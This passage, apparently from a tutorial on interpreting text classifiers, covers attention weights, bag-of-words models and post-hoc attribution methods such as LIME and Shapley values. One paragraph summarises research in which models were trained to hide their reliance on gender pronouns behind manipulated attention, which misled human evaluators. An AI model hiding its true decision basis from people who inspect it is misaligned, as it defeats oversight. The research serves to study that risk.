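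The trained model's coefficients are plausible as well as exact. "Not" and "bad" have negative coefficients, and "not bad" has a positive one. For phrases of one or two words, the coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.63 with human sentiment ratings, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary model with a separate coefficient per phrase. For three-word phrases, the correlation was 0.71 for the same model, which had not trained on them, and 0.49 for an ordinary model that had.

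Accuracy improved as well. Singh and colleagues reduced the tasks with more than two classes to two opposite ones for this comparison:

| Model | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes | SST, 2 classes | Emotion in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary n-gram classifier | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| Aug-Linear, single words only | 86.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 87.2 |
| Aug-Linear | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
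| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The second row uses BERT's vectors but no phrases, and it is barely better than the ordinary classifier on two datasets and worse on the other two, so most of the gain comes from combining good vectors with phrases. BERT itself, which processes the whole text at once, is still 4 to 6 points ahead. Using Aug-Linear only where it is confident, and BERT for the remaining texts, narrows the gap. When Aug-Linear handled half of the texts, accuracy was on average only half a point below that of BERT alone, and that half of the decisions came with an exact explanation.

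Some of the earlier problems return with phrase scores. In a model that includes both single words and pairs, a text that contains "not bad" also contains "not" and "bad", so all three coefficients enter the sum. A reader who looks only at the positive coefficient of "not bad" may overestimate the phrase's effect, so it is safer to add up the three. The table shows exactly how much each phrase counts, but not why BERT produced a vector that gives "without resorting" a positive coefficient.

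Short phrases also miss combinations of distant words. In *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, the same method predicted activity in small regions of a listener's brain from the words of a story. Two regions seemed to respond to "says" together with "me" or "you". An additive model has trouble capturing this because the two words may be too far apart to fall within one phrase. The same problem occurs in reviews. In one sentence from the negation test, a reviewer credits an actor with "immense physical prowess" and then, after a "but", says that he is "simply not an actor". The DAN classified it as positive. A sum over phrases can classify the sentence correctly if the last phrase outweighs the praise, but the later words cannot reduce the weight of the praise itself.

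## Weights that depend on the other words in the text

NBOW2 computes a word's importance weight from its vector and the anchor vector, so "dull" has the same weight in every review. If a softmax replaces the sigmoid, the weight also depends on the other words in the review:

α_w = exp(v_w·a) / Σ exp(v_j·a)

The sum runs over all the words j in the text. The weights in a text add up to 1, so the model no longer divides by n, and the weighted average is z = Σ α_w v_w. This turns NBOW2 into a model with attention. Researchers first developed attention for machine translation, and transformers use it in every layer. In this model, the weights apply directly to word vectors.

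The next table uses the word vectors from "The dull plot", with a = (0, 2), u = (1.5, 0) and no bias:

| Text | Weight of "the" | Weight of "dull" | Weight of "plot" | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dull | 0.007 | 0.993 | – | −2.98 | 0.05 |
| The dull plot | 0.003 | 0.498 | 0.498 | −1.49 | 0.18 |

"Plot" has a score of zero and adds nothing to the logit directly, but including it halves the weight of "dull", which halves the logit. Adding a second "the" would leave the logit at −1.49, because the word would get almost no weight. With the sigmoid, the second "the" would move the logit from −0.88 to −0.66 because it increases n.

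There is still a fixed number per word behind these changing weights. The ratio between two words' weights is exp(v_w·a − v_j·a), which is the same in every text that contains both. Written out, the logit is

u·z = Σ exp(v_w·a)(u·v_w) / Σ exp(v_w·a)

The denominator is always positive, so the numerator alone determines the label. A plain NBOW model with the vectors exp(v_w·a) v_w would therefore give every text the same label as the attention model, and the two would differ only in confidence. (A bias adds b to each u·v_w in the numerator, which doesn't change the argument.) So attention over word vectors cannot classify "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" all correctly either.

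### Polarity scores and attention scores

Why does training give some words more attention than others? Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, analysed this model with one addition, a scaling factor λ. They describe each word by two numbers that do not depend on the text:

- The polarity score is u·v_w, the same score as in NBOW.
- The attention score is (v_w·a)/λ, which the softmax converts into an attention weight.

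They argue that the attention score is the better measure of a word's overall importance, because the weight only compares a word with the rest of its text. In "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, but "progress" got the largest weight because its score was the least negative.

As with the sigmoid, the derivative of the loss shows which way training pushes a score. For one occurrence of a word, the push on its attention score is

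(y − p) α_w (u·v_w − u·z)

The direction of the push on a word here depends on whether the word's score is above or below the logit of the whole text, rather than above or below zero as with the sigmoid. The pushes in a text always add up to zero. For example, if "The dull plot" has a negative label, they are +0.137 for "dull", −0.136 for "plot" and −0.001 for "the".

This corrects a weakness of the sigmoid version, in which training does not push the weight of "plot" up or down, so a neutral word can keep a high weight. The softmax version pushes a neutral word's weight down in every text that the model classifies correctly, because the word's score is below the logit of a positive text and above that of a negative one.

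But training can change an attention score only by moving v_w and a, and moving v_w changes the polarity score too. To keep track of this, Sun and Lu use two sums over all occurrences of a word in the training texts. The first, π_w, adds up (y − p)α_w. It is positive for words from positive texts, negative for words from negative texts and close to zero for neutral words. The second, ρ_w, adds up the pushes above and is positive for predictive words of either class. One step of gradient descent then changes the two scores by these amounts, apart from a common factor:

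| Score | Term | Amount | Effect on predictive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | A | (u·a/λ) ρ_w | Moves both classes the same way |
| Polarity | B | ‖u‖² π_w | Raises positive words, lowers negative ones |
| Polarity | C | Σ (y − p) α_j (v_w·v_j) | Same as B, by moving u |
| Attention | D | (u·a/λ) π_w | Moves the two classes in opposite directions |
| Attention | E | (‖a‖²/λ²) ρ_w | Raises both classes |
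| Attention | F | (1/λ²) Σ (y − p) α_j (u·v_j − u·z)(v_w·v_j) | Raises both classes, by moving a |

The sums in C and F run over every word j in every training text. Terms B, C, E and F have the desired effects. Terms A and D are side effects that appear only if u and a are not at right angles, because moving a positive word's vector along u then also moves it towards or away from a, which changes its attention score.

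Sun and Lu treat ρ_w as roughly zero for neutral words. On balance, it must be negative for these words, because the pushes cancel within each text and any gain for the predictive words is a loss for the rest. This correction only widens the gap Sun and Lu describe.

The scaling factor λ determines which terms dominate. Raising λ from 10 to 100 divides D by 10 but E and F by 100, if everything else stays the same. With a large λ, D can therefore dominate, and positive and negative words get attention scores of opposite sign. With a very small λ, A becomes large and distorts the polarity scores. λ is commonly set to the square root of the number of entries in a vector.

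### Good accuracy with misleading attention scores

Sun and Lu tested this on SST, IMDB and two parts of 20 Newsgroups, using vectors with 100 entries and random starting values. These are the accuracies of the model that applies attention directly to word vectors:

| λ | SST | IMDB | Hockey or baseball | Motorcycles, medicine or guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
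| 10 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 94.5 |

After training, they compared neutral words with predictive words, meaning those at least three times as common in one class as in the other. With λ = 10, the predictive words generally had higher attention scores. With λ = 100, the positive words in SST had lower attention scores than the neutral ones, as expected from term D. Reading those scores as importance would wrongly suggest that positive words matter little in classifying film reviews.

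But accuracy fell by only one point. A large λ makes all the attention weights in a text nearly equal, so the model turns into plain NBOW and relies on its polarity scores, which remained sensible. Sun and Lu also tried penalising the overlap between u and a. This generally restored a sensible order even with a large λ, but did not noticeably improve accuracy.

The low accuracies at the top of the table fit Sheikh and colleagues' explanation for the softmax's poor results, because a small λ concentrates the weight on very few words.

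### What the first training step learns

Sun and Lu's argument relies on approximations and a symmetrical dataset. In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) proved two results about nearly the same model. They used a fixed, unit-length output vector u and randomly initialized the word vectors and the anchor vector.

The first result concerns a single step of gradient descent. For a word s, let f_s be its number of occurrences in positive texts minus its number in negative texts, divided by the total number of words in the training set. A step of size η then moves the word's vector by

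(η/2) f_s u

plus a small error. The reason is fairly simple. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so all attention scores start close to zero. Each word in a text of T words gets a weight of about 1/T, and every prediction is about 1/2. Each occurrence of a word therefore moves its vector by about η/(2T) along u if the text is positive, or against u if it is negative, and averaging over the texts gives the formula. The anchor vector hardly moves. In other words, the first step is almost the same as a step in plain NBOW.

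A large f_s does not always mean strong evidence. A word that occurs 100 times, always in positive reviews, has a difference of 100. One that occurs 5,100 times in positive reviews and 4,900 times in negative ones has a difference of 200, so its vector moves twice as far even though the word is weak evidence of whether any single review is positive.

For the second result, Wu and colleagues froze the word vectors after that step and trained only the anchor vector. They assumed that each text contains exactly one predictive word, which never occurs in the other class, and that all other words are equally common in both classes. Under these assumptions, the anchor vector grows without limit. If its direction settles, every predictive word ends up with the highest attention score in its text, though an irrelevant word might tie with it. If a further condition rules out such ties, the softmax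 puts practically all the weight on the predictive word.

The anchor vector should end up close to the sum of the predictive words' random starting vectors and nearly perpendicular to u. This lets both positive and negative words get high attention scores, and it removes side effects A and D.

The assumption rules out harder cases, such as "waste" and "time" jointly contributing to a prediction or "Gatsby" offsetting the effect of "great". For a dataset of 100 texts with ten words each, the proof's conditions also require vectors with more than 10^121 entries. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so experiments are needed to determine whether real models behave this way.

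Wu and colleagues trained the model on IMDB and Yelp reviews, this time adjusting all the parameters until convergence. They plotted each word's scores against its one-sidedness, which is the difference between its positive and negative counts divided by its total count. The polarity score rose with one-sidedness, and the attention score was higher for strongly one-sided words of either class, much as in the theory.

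However, they had removed stopwords and any token that occurred fewer than 50 times. Stopwords are so common that even a slight imbalance between the classes can give them a large f_s while their one-sidedness stays near zero. The plots therefore omit the words for which the theory's measure and the plotted one are likely to differ most, and they can't show whether attention learns to ignore words like "the".

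### Attention weights compared with other measures

Most models with attention apply it to the output of an encoder, a network that takes the word vectors and computes a new vector for each position in the text, usually from the surrounding words as well. Highlighting the words with the highest attention weights became a popular way to explain such models. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) argues that anyone who uses the weights this way needs to check them against the model's behaviour.

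Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran the checks that started the dispute. They compared attention weights with two other measures. One was the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with a small change to a word's input, and the other was the change in output after deleting the word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Besides an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, they tested an encoder that transforms each word vector separately, without mixing in other words. These are the average correlations between attention and gradients, with a range where the two classes differed:

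| Task | LSTM encoder | Encoder without mixing |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News, two topics | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hospital notes, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |

Deletion gave a similar picture: the correlation with attention was about 0.375 higher on average without mixing.

Some of the agreement in the right-hand column results from the method, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. If attention applies directly to word vectors, such a gradient is proportional to the word's contribution, α_w(u·v_w), so the attention weight is one of its two factors. Their encoder without mixing adds a small non-linear layer, but much the same reasoning applies.

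### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would have changed a model's prediction. They shuffled the weights of trained models among the words, and they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the LSTM model paid most attention to "waste", in "what a waste of time". Moving the attention to "was" left the predicted probability of "positive" at 0.01, and shuffling the weights typically changed it by 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts and concluded that it is misleading to highlight attended words as the reason for a prediction. One exception was recognising diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and changing the attention in positive cases did change the prediction.

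Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to this second test. Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes them with parameters learned together with all its others. No actual model had produced the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

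They therefore trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. These models succeeded, but their weights could not differ from the originals as much as weights chosen separately for each text. On IMDB, one such model reached an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. (F1 is an accuracy measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms.) *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it did not produce different attention weights. The ability to change attention while keeping similar predictions may therefore depend partly on the classification task being simple.

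Attention adds little on some of these tasks. When Wiegreffe and Pinter made all the weights in a text equal, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. It fell more on diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. On tasks where equal weights work almost as well as learned ones, it's not surprising that shuffled weights do too.

Their most interesting test gave attention weights from one model to another. The receiving model transformed each word separately, so it could not mix in context itself. Its F1 scores depended on where the weights came from:

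| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the receiving model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the LSTM's weights capture something real about which words matter. That is fair as a claim about how useful a word is for the task, but it doesn't show how much the LSTM relied on the word. The weights may also carry more than word importance. The LSTM processes the whole text before assigning them, so if it gives high weights to praise in good reviews and to complaints in bad ones, the weights themselves reveal its prediction.

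### Removing the words with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a form of erasure in which they set attention weights to zero one at a time, starting with the highest, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, until the model changed its decision. If the weights rank importance well, the decision should change after few removals. They trained models on Yahoo questions and on IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, using either a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that mixes in only two neighbours on either side of each word, or no encoder.

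Models with the recurrent encoder often changed their decisions only after a large share of the words had been removed, even though most attention weights in a long text are tiny. The convolutional models changed their decisions sooner, and the models without an encoder sooner still. In the models with an encoder, ranking words by the gradient with respect to each attention weight usually worked better than ranking them by the weight itself. In every one of these models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Without an encoder, attention generally did as well as the gradient or better, and the product of the two was often best. Leaving out the recurrent encoder and applying attention directly to the words lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

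Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted the words themselves rather than their attention weights. This is the average share of the words they had to delete to change a decision, across five datasets:

| Encoder | Ranked by attention weight | Ranked by weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|
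| BERT | 59% | 52% |
| LSTM | 56% | 44% |
| GRU (a similar recurrent network) | 57% | 43% |
| Convolutional | 45% | 27% |
| Each word separately | 41% | 17% |

Comparisons down a column need some care. Serrano and Smith noticed that even random removal mostly changed decisions sooner in models without an encoder, so part of the difference is that these models' decisions are easier to change. Comparisons across a row are safer because they concern the same model. The largest relative improvement is in the bottom row.

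That improvement follows from the earlier arithmetic. The gradient of the logit with respect to an attention weight is the polarity score of the vector at that position, and multiplying it by the weight gives the word's contribution, α_w(u·v_w). The bottom row therefore compares importance weights with contributions, and using contributions cuts the number of deletions by more than half. Attention weights have the same shortcoming here as the weights in NBOW2.

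### Why mixing makes the difference

Even this product works much less well with BERT or a recurrent encoder, because the vector at each position also carries information from other words. Suppose a simple encoder replaces each vector in "The dull plot" with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours. The words' polarity scores are 0.15, −3 and 0. After averaging, the scores at their positions are −1.425, −0.95 and −1.5. The position of "plot" now has the most negative score, entirely because of "dull".

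A model could put all its attention on that position and get a logit of −1.5, and a reader would see "plot" highlighted. Setting the attention on "dull" to zero would change nothing, since it was already zero, but deleting "dull" from the text would raise the logit to 0.075. The attention weights correctly describe how the final layer uses the positions, but they misrepresent which words affect the logit.

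*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that this happens in trained models. The researchers trained models to classify short biographies whose label depended only on gender pronouns, while putting almost no attention on those pronouns. Accuracy stayed at 99% or more. They then set the attention on the pronouns to zero. The LSTM model still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its encoder had already copied the information to other positions. Accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, for a model with attention directly over word vectors.

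The second model's attention weights obscured its reliance on pronouns in another way. As the pronouns' weights shrank, their vectors grew longer and compensated. The same trade-off lets NBOW2 models with different weights make identical predictions. A table of contributions would have revealed the reliance, since a small weight times a large score is still a large contribution. For the LSTM, even a table of contributions would highlight the wrong words.

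Such models can mislead people. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students highlighted biographies from models that used gender to help tell surgeons from other physicians. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, and they rated the highlighting almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for hiding what it uses, so the study shows that attention weights can conceal this, not that they usually do.

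Chrysostomou and Aletras tried to reduce some of the problems that mixing causes by borrowing from bag-of-words models. In the simplest version, the model learns one extra number per word and uses it to compute a score from the word's original vector, before any mixing. This score is the same in every text, and the model uses it to multiply the attention-weighted vector at the word's position. Accuracy stayed about the same. When they deleted words in order of weight × gradient, the share they had to delete to change the prediction fell from 44% to 20% for the LSTM and from 52% to 29% for BERT. It fell only from 17% to 15% for the encoder that treats each word separately and so does no mixing.

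The attention weights alone improved much less, and on one test they got worse. Deleting the single most attended word changed 4.8% of the LSTM's decisions, down from 6.2%. This makes sense if part of each word's importance has moved into the new score, which the attention weights don't show.

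## Comparison with gradients, LIME, Shapley values and word deletion

An LSTM or BERT has no fixed table of word scores, so people explain its decisions with post-hoc methods, which analyse a model after training. NBOW2 is a useful test case for these methods because their results can be compared with its exact word contributions. For the invented review "The dull plot", the contributions are +0.002 for "the", −0.881 for "dull" and 0 for "plot", which add up to the logit of −0.878.

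### Gradients

One common score for a word is the length of the gradient of the logit with respect to the word's vector. In NBOW the gradient is u/n for every word, so its length is the same for all of them and cannot show which words mattered. In NBOW2 the gradient is

(1/n)[α_w u + α_w(1 − α_w)(u·v_w) a]

and its length is 0.49 for "dull", 0.44 for "plot" and 0.02 for "the". "Plot" scores almost as high as "dull" because a small change to its vector would move the logit, even though the vector it actually has contributes nothing.

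Gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient with the word's vector. In NBOW this is (u·v_w)/n, exactly the word's contribution. In NBOW2 it is the contribution multiplied by

1 + (1 − α_w)(a·v_w)

The extra factor arises because changing a word's vector also changes its importance weight. For "dull" it is 1.24, so the word gets −1.091 instead of −0.881, and the scores no longer add up to the logit. The factor never exceeds 1.28, but it is negative for any word with a weight below about 0.22, so the method gives the wrong sign to the words that NBOW2 has learned to downweight most. For example, "the" contributes +0.002 but gets −0.004, although both amounts are tiny.

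Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradients at several points. It starts from a baseline, such as a zero vector for every word, and moves all the vectors in small steps to their real values. It then takes the dot product of each word's average gradient with the total change in that word's vector. In NBOW2 each word's part of the logit depends only on its own vector, so this product equals the word's part at the end minus its part at the start, apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps. A zero vector contributes nothing, so with a zero baseline the result is the word's contribution. With any other baseline, the method subtracts what the baseline vector would have contributed in the word's place.

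### Taking words away

Word deletion scores a word by the logit of the full text minus the logit without the word. If "without" means that the word's vector becomes zero while n stays at 3, the score is again the contribution. But deleting a word from a text also makes the text shorter. The score is then

(α_w(u·v_w) − s)/(n − 1)

where s is the logit of the full text without the bias. For "plot" this is (0 + 0.878)/2 = +0.439. Deleting "plot" lowers the logit from −0.878 to −1.318 because "dull" now makes up half the text instead of a third. A word that the model treats as perfectly neutral therefore looks like praise. In effect, deletion compares each word with the average word of the text, and the scores always add up to zero.

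Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. For a text, imagine adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the logit changes when a given word joins. The word's Shapley value is the average of those changes:

φ_w = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with w) − f(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other words, and f(S) is the logit when only the words in S are present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the four conditions that together make this formula unique. The scores must add up to the total change in output, interchangeable inputs must get equal scores, an input that never changes the output must get zero, and the scores for a sum of two models must be the sum of the two models' scores.

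The conditions do not specify how f(S) handles words outside S. If those words become zero vectors, "dull" changes the logit by −0.881 whenever it is added, so its Shapley value equals its contribution. If they are removed from the text, the change depends on the order in which words are added. It is −2.64 when "dull" is added first and −0.88 when it is added last. For NBOW2, the Shapley value is then the word's contribution plus (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) times its deletion score, which gives −1.616 for "dull" and +0.366 for "plot".

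LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many copies of a text, removes random words from each and records the model's output. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, and its coefficients are the word scores. Copies that keep more of the words count for more in the fit, and a setting called the bandwidth controls how much more. If removal means a zero vector, NBOW2's logit is already a linear function of which words are present, so LIME recovers the contributions. If it means deletion, LIME gives something else again:

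| Method | Absent word | the | dull | plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | – | +0.002 | −0.881 | 0 |
| Gradient length | – | 0.024 | 0.488 | 0.440 |
| Gradient × input | – | −0.004 | −1.091 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley, LIME | Zero vector, n = 3 | +0.002 | −0.881 | 0 |
| Deletion | Deleted | +0.443 | −0.882 | +0.439 |
| Shapley | Deleted | +0.371 | −1.616 | +0.366 |
| LIME, default bandwidth | Deleted | +0.546 | −1.095 | +0.541 |
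| LIME, very wide bandwidth | Deleted | +0.225 | −1.762 | +0.220 |

(The LIME rows assume unlimited copies and a fit to the logit.)

Shapley values and LIME agree when absence means a zero vector, and the scores from each method change when absence is defined differently. Two methods can therefore give different results for the same model without either being wrong, as is the case here. All four deletion rows rank the words from most positive to most negative in the same order as the contributions. The zero point differs between rows, which changes the colour in which a typical display would highlight "plot".

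### Other meanings of absence

In NBOW2, changing the baseline only shifts each score by a fixed amount, but in a model where inputs interact, it can change how credit is divided among them. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that computes x₁x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

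Shapley values also depend on whether an absent input is replaced with a reference value or estimated from the inputs that remain. The two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, which words are not. In the earlier example, "waste" and "time" always occur together in the training reviews and jointly contribute −0.4 to a 20-word review. In one of the three equally accurate models, the whole contribution came from "waste", and "time" had a score of zero. If an absent word is replaced with a zero vector, that model's Shapley values are −0.4 for "waste" and 0 for "time". If an absent word is estimated from the rest of the text, either word is enough to infer the other, so the two share the credit equally. Each then gets about −0.2 in all three models, provided that the pair is rare.

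The second approach therefore gives a stable answer where the contributions varied arbitrarily from model to model, but it also gives credit to a word the model ignores. The better choice depends on whether the explanation should describe the model or the relationship between words and labels, which was also the disagreement over "Gatsby".

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they want researchers to report the baseline and the treatment of absent inputs alongside the scores. These choices evidently matter in practice. In a comparison they cite of six attribution methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

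### What LIME returns for simple text models

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derived the word weights LIME produces for models simple enough to analyse. By default, LIME makes 5,000 copies of the text. For each copy, it chooses how many distinct words to remove, with every number equally likely, then picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. Many copies are therefore missing most of the original text.

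For a linear classifier on tf-idf values, they found that a word's LIME score is about

1.36 × coefficient × tf-idf value

A word's contribution is its coefficient times its tf-idf value, so LIME gets the relative sizes right. The factor of 1.36 has the same cause as the odd score for "plot". The classifier scales each text's tf-idf vector to length 1, so removing some words raises the values of the others. Mardaoui and Garreau derived their formula for a very wide bandwidth, with some approximations, but the formula closely matched LIME's output at the default setting. They also analysed small decision trees, such as a rule that applies if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words large scores and all others scores near zero.

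LIME's bandwidth is a weak point because there is no principled way to choose it. In one example, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25. LIME normally explains the probability rather than the logit, so even with zero vectors it would only approximate the contributions of an NBOW2 model.

LIME also works well on linear models of tabular data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proved that its scores for a linear model are proportional to the model's coefficients, and that it ignores inputs the model does not use. For models that divide the data into regions and predict one value in each, the paper found artefacts in LIME's scores that can mislead.

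### LIME, gradients and attention

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, did the same kind of analysis for a classifier with a single layer of attention. Their version of LIME replaces a removed word with a placeholder token instead of deleting it. With one set of attention weights and a text of distinct words, the LIME score of a word is approximately

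(3/2) × [α_w(u·v_w) − α_p(u·v_p)]

where p is the placeholder in the same position, and v is the vector that the attention layer averages. This is the word's contribution minus the placeholder's, times a constant. A word therefore gets a score near zero if it resembles the placeholder, and a placeholder that happens to lean positive makes neutral words look negative. Lopardo and colleagues accordingly recommend choosing it carefully.

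The gradient in this model has two parts. One is proportional to the attention weight times the output vector, which helps explain why attention weights and gradients correlate in simple models. The other depends on how far the word's score is from the text's average.

Lopardo and colleagues agree with critics of attention as an explanation because attention weights, like the importance weights in NBOW2, have no sign and leave out the output layer. In their example of a sentiment prediction, every method they tried gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. Only the attention weights ranked "popular" first. Their proofs cover one layer, without the mixing that makes deeper models hard to explain, so the results show that these problems occur even in the easiest case.

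### Shapley values for naive Bayes

A naive Bayes classifier is also a sum of separate parts, and Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, studied a version with a learned weight for each input. With two classes, an input contributes

weight × ln( p(value | positive) / p(value | negative) )

This contribution resembles NBOW2's product of an unsigned weight and a signed score. The Shapley value is the contribution minus its average over the training data.

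Suppose the input is whether a review contains "awful", and the weight is 1. In the invented collection of 1,000 reviews from the first section, 20 of the 500 positive reviews and 180 of the 500 negative ones contain the word. Its presence contributes ln(0.04/0.36) = −2.20 and its absence ln(0.96/0.64) = +0.41. The average over all the reviews is −0.12, and subtracting it gives Shapley values of −2.08 for presence and +0.52 for absence. The absence of "awful" therefore counts towards a positive classification, whereas in NBOW2 a word outside the text contributes nothing.

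Subtracting a constant leaves the differences between texts unchanged. If "awful" counts against one review 2.6 more than against another, it does so on either measure. Lemaire and Clérot use this to prove that the distance between two cases is the same in Shapley values as in log-odds contributions. They tested the distances on twelve tabular datasets, not on text, but the proof applies to any such classifier. Estimating Shapley values by sampling would be wasted effort for a model like this.

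### Agreement between built-in and post-hoc scores

For models in practical use, the comparison has to be empirical. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, trained a linear SVM, boosted decision trees (XGBoost), an LSTM with attention and BERT on three tasks: Yelp reviews, SST, and telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They compared each model's built-in measure of word importance with LIME and with SHAP, a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values. The built-in measure is the absolute value of the coefficient for the SVM, the average reduction in loss when splitting on the word for the trees, and the attention weight for the two neural networks.

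The important words of the SVM and the trees resembled each other more than they resembled those of the neural networks, whichever method they used. On SST, the trees and the LSTM agreed on the top one or two words less often than random choice would. Within a single model, the methods generally agreed least for the networks. Lai and colleagues print the ten most important words for one Yelp review, and the overlap between the built-in list and LIME's list varies widely:

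| Model | Accuracy on Yelp | Words on both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 88.8 | 9 of 10 |
| Linear SVM | 92.3 | 5 of 10 |
| LSTM with attention | 93.9 | 5 of 10 |
| BERT | 95.5 | 1 of 10 |

One review is weak evidence. The SVM's low overlap is surprising because LIME provably works on linear models, but two choices in the study probably explain it. The built-in score is the coefficient alone, not the coefficient times the word's value in the text. Also, the SVM outputs only a class, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME a probability of 0.999 or 0.001. LIME's scores therefore reflected only whether removing words changed the decision, not how far the SVM's underlying score moved.

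Agreement between methods was not much higher for the top word than for the top ten, although Lai and colleagues had expected methods to at least agree on the most important word. Two models often did not rely on more similar words when they predicted the same label, which was also contrary to expectation. LIME made different models look more alike than their built-in scores did. Lai and colleagues attribute this to LIME's dependence only on a model's predictions and not on how the model produces them. That is convenient for comparing models, but it could also hide real differences between them.

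### Relevance in an SVM and a convolutional network

*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) compares two classifiers with almost equal accuracy on 20 Newsgroups: a linear SVM on tf-idf values (80.1%) and a convolutional network on word2vec vectors (80.2%). It explains both with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the logit back through the network and gives each unit a share in proportion to what it added to the layer above. For the SVM, a word's relevance is its coefficient times its tf-idf value, plus an equal share of the bias.

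Arras and colleagues first tested the method on the network by deleting up to 50 words from each of 4,963 messages. Deleting the words with the highest relevance lowered accuracy faster than deleting those with the largest squared gradients. For messages that the network had misclassified, deleting the words with the most negative relevance for the true class raised accuracy the most. Squared gradients were of little use for this because squaring removes the sign. They deleted a word by setting its vector to zero, and they warn in a footnote that this is not comparable to deleting a word from the SVM's input. The same ambiguity about what deletion means produced two different scores for "plot".

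They then asked which of the two models is easier to explain. The SVM's most relevant words for medicine included "she", which occurs 18 times in one message, and those for space included "henry", a name that appears mostly in that newsgroup. The network's lists contained almost nothing but topical words. To put a number on the difference, they turned each message into a single vector by weighting its words by relevance, then classified the vectors by their nearest neighbours:

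| Word weights | SVM words | word2vec vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 66.7 | 62.1 |
| Tf-idf | 75.9 | 68.2 |
| Relevance | 79.8 | 80.8 |

Arras and colleagues conclude that the network has more "explanatory power", but its lead is only one point and is significant only at the 10% level. The relevance scores are also computed for the class each model predicted, so the weighting may simply encode that prediction. Both accuracies in the last row are close to the models' own, which fits this explanation. If the SVM does rely on "henry", a list that includes the name is a good explanation of a flawed model. The network's cleaner list is more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

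### Planted shortcuts

With an LSTM or BERT, nobody knows the right word scores in advance, but researchers can plant a right answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial tokens to training texts so that the tokens alone determined the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one token means "positive" and another means "negative".
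- **Token in context:** the same two tokens count only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

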